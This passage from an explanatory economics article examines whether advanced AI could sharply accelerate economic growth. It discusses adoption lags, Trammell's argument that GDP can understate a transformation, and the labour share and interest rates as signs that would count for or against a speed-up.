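Output could stay on trend for some years even if Clark is right about the technology, because firms have to reorganise work before a new machine makes them more productive. If AI could eventually raise output by 50 per cent, it would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth if firms adopted it evenly over 20 years, and more than 8 if they did so over five.

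Investment also takes time. In Anthropic's model, the economy can't add capital fast enough to keep up with demand, so part of the early gain goes to the owners of existing capital as higher returns. Regulation could cause longer delays. The economist Philip Trammell finds it plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated rules could hold growth down for two or three decades. He doubts that rules such as occupational licensing could do so permanently, because some country would eventually allow machines to do the work.

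Such delays make the current figures hard to interpret. Korinek and colleagues note that AI has had little visible effect on the labour market as a whole, which is consistent with either modest future effects or the very beginning of extreme ones. The three scenarios in their model hardly diverge before 2028, so Stanford's neutral readings for growth in July 2026 are what one would expect in any of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

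But a long lag also counts against the fastest forecasts. An economy cannot double every month if it takes years to approve and build a power station. Anyone who attributes today's ordinary growth to slow adoption has to explain why adoption would later take only weeks.

### How GDP could miss a transformation

Measured growth might stay modest even after machines had transformed production. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, bases this argument on how statisticians calculate growth. They average the growth in the quantity of each good, giving more weight to goods on which people spend more:

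growth = Σ (share of spending on each good × growth in its quantity)

In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more of their money on music. Measured growth falls to 3 per cent when music takes half of all spending, and continues falling towards 1 per cent. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music as well.

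Machines that invented new goods quickly could have the same effect. In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but growth never accelerates because people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Books already work a little like this. Anyone can get unlimited free digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books.

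Kurzweil has a different complaint, that GDP leaves out free digital services. Statisticians could largely correct for this by asking people what the services are worth to them. They can't fix Trammell's problem with better data, because it arises whenever people change what they buy as they get richer.

He still thinks GDP growth could rise sharply, with an even chance that it peaks above ten times its present rate, or roughly 30 per cent a year for the world economy. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human company, will permanently hold growth below that level. If machines do automate everything, he considers growth at millions of times the present rate a natural central case, noting that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and that machines might do better.

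The argument makes the forecast harder to test, because if slow growth is compatible with a transformation, believers need to name some other measurement that could prove them wrong. Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how quickly we consume the resources of the universe. For living standards, *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) looks at how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, since life is worth more to people who live better.

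Energy use is also an imperfect measure of growth. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s, so computing can expand enormously without using more power. But Hanson's forecast is about the output of the whole economy, including factories and buildings, and GDP remains a fair test of it.

### Readings that would count for or against

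Several years of rising growth without a preceding slump would be much better evidence of a speed-up than a single fast year, which may only be a rebound like that of 2021. US growth of 4 or 5 per cent would fit Anthropic's substantial scenario without pointing to a singularity, but growth of 10 per cent and still rising would be hard to explain without one.

Ordinary growth today is evidence against early dates for the speed-up, but only weak evidence against the claim that capable machines would cause one. That claim can't be tested until the machines exist and firms are using them. If growth were still 2 or 3 per cent ten years after machines had taken over most jobs, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

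The labour share is a better guide to whether people are becoming peripheral in income. In the figures Nordhaus used, it had been falling by about half a percentage point a year. Anthropic's extreme scenario requires a fall of 15 points by 2030, or nearly 4 points a year. A fall that fast, together with faster growth, would support both the growth claim and the income claim. If the share fell while growth stayed normal, people would be losing income to capital without any singularity. A steady or rising share while machines did most of the work would suggest that the remaining human tasks were holding the economy back.

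A speed-up could show up first in interest rates, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. More productive machines should also raise the return on capital. Nordhaus wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero, but this is hard to reconcile with his own equation, in which each unit of capital produces more and more.

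Hanson's 1998 saving model, in which investors want an annual return of 3 per cent plus the growth rate of consumption per person, gives a rough size for the effect. If investors were certain that this growth would jump from 2 to 15 per cent in five years, they would want an average of 11.5 per cent on a ten-year loan instead of 5 per cent. If they thought the jump had only a one in ten chance of happening, they would want about 5.5 per cent.

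A rise of half a percentage point in real interest rates is too small to interpret with confidence, because heavier government borrowing could easily cause it. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded real rates as mild evidence but said they were not decisively outside their historical range. People who feared a catastrophe might also save less, which would push rates up even if nobody expected a boom. Low rates would be weak evidence against the forecast, because investors can be wrong. A rise of five points or more would be much harder to attribute to government borrowing, and it could come years before output accelerated.
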